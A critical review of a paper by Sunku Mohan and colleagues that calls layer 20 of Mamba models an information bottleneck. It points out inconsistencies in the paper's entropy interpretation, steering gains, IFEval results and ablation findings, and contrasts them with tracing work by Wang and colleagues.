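Entropy peaked at layer 20, at 1.19, compared with 1.02 at layer 19 and 0.92 at layer 21. The paper interprets this peak as diverse information passing through a narrow set of parameters. The slides by Sunku Mohan and colleagues give the opposite rule, that high entropy means diverse flow and low entropy means a bottleneck, but still identify layer 20 as the bottleneck because of its peak. By that rule, the bottleneck would be in layers 22 and 23, whose entropy was 0.70. Effective rank, another measure in the paper, also peaked at layer 20, which suggests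 that activity in that layer spreads over more dimensions than in the neighbouring layers.

To test the idea, Sunku Mohan and colleagues steered the layer by multiplying the activations in 435 of its 768 dimensions by 5 and in another 155 by 2, about three quarters of the dimensions in total. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven SSMs and six benchmarks. In mamba-130m, retrieval of a hidden sentence rose from 84% to 92%.

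Other results in the paper are less favourable. On the text used for tuning, the better of the two factors raised next-token accuracy only from 47.0% to 48.5%. In a comparison of layers on IFEval, a test of following instructions, steering layer 20 gave 72.5%, the same score as without steering, and steering the neighbouring layers lowered the score. Elsewhere, the paper reports a gain of 17.5% on the same benchmark.

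Removing layer 20 altogether raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77.0%, while removing layer 19 or 21 lowered it to about a third. If most of the information the task needs had to pass through layer 20 to reach the final position, removing the layer should have lowered accuracy, as zeroing layer 39 did in mamba-370m. Sunku Mohan and colleagues argue instead that the layer restricts the flow of information, so the model does better without it. The paper also reports that ablation at layer 20 changes the model's output far more than ablation at either neighbour, with a KL divergence of 813 compared with 1. It is hard to see how such a large change could make the predictions more accurate.

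None of these measurements follows a token's information to the final position, so layer 20 isn't a bottleneck in the sense that layer 39 is. Wang and colleagues did trace such information in mamba-130m, and found that layer 17 had a much larger effect than layer 20.
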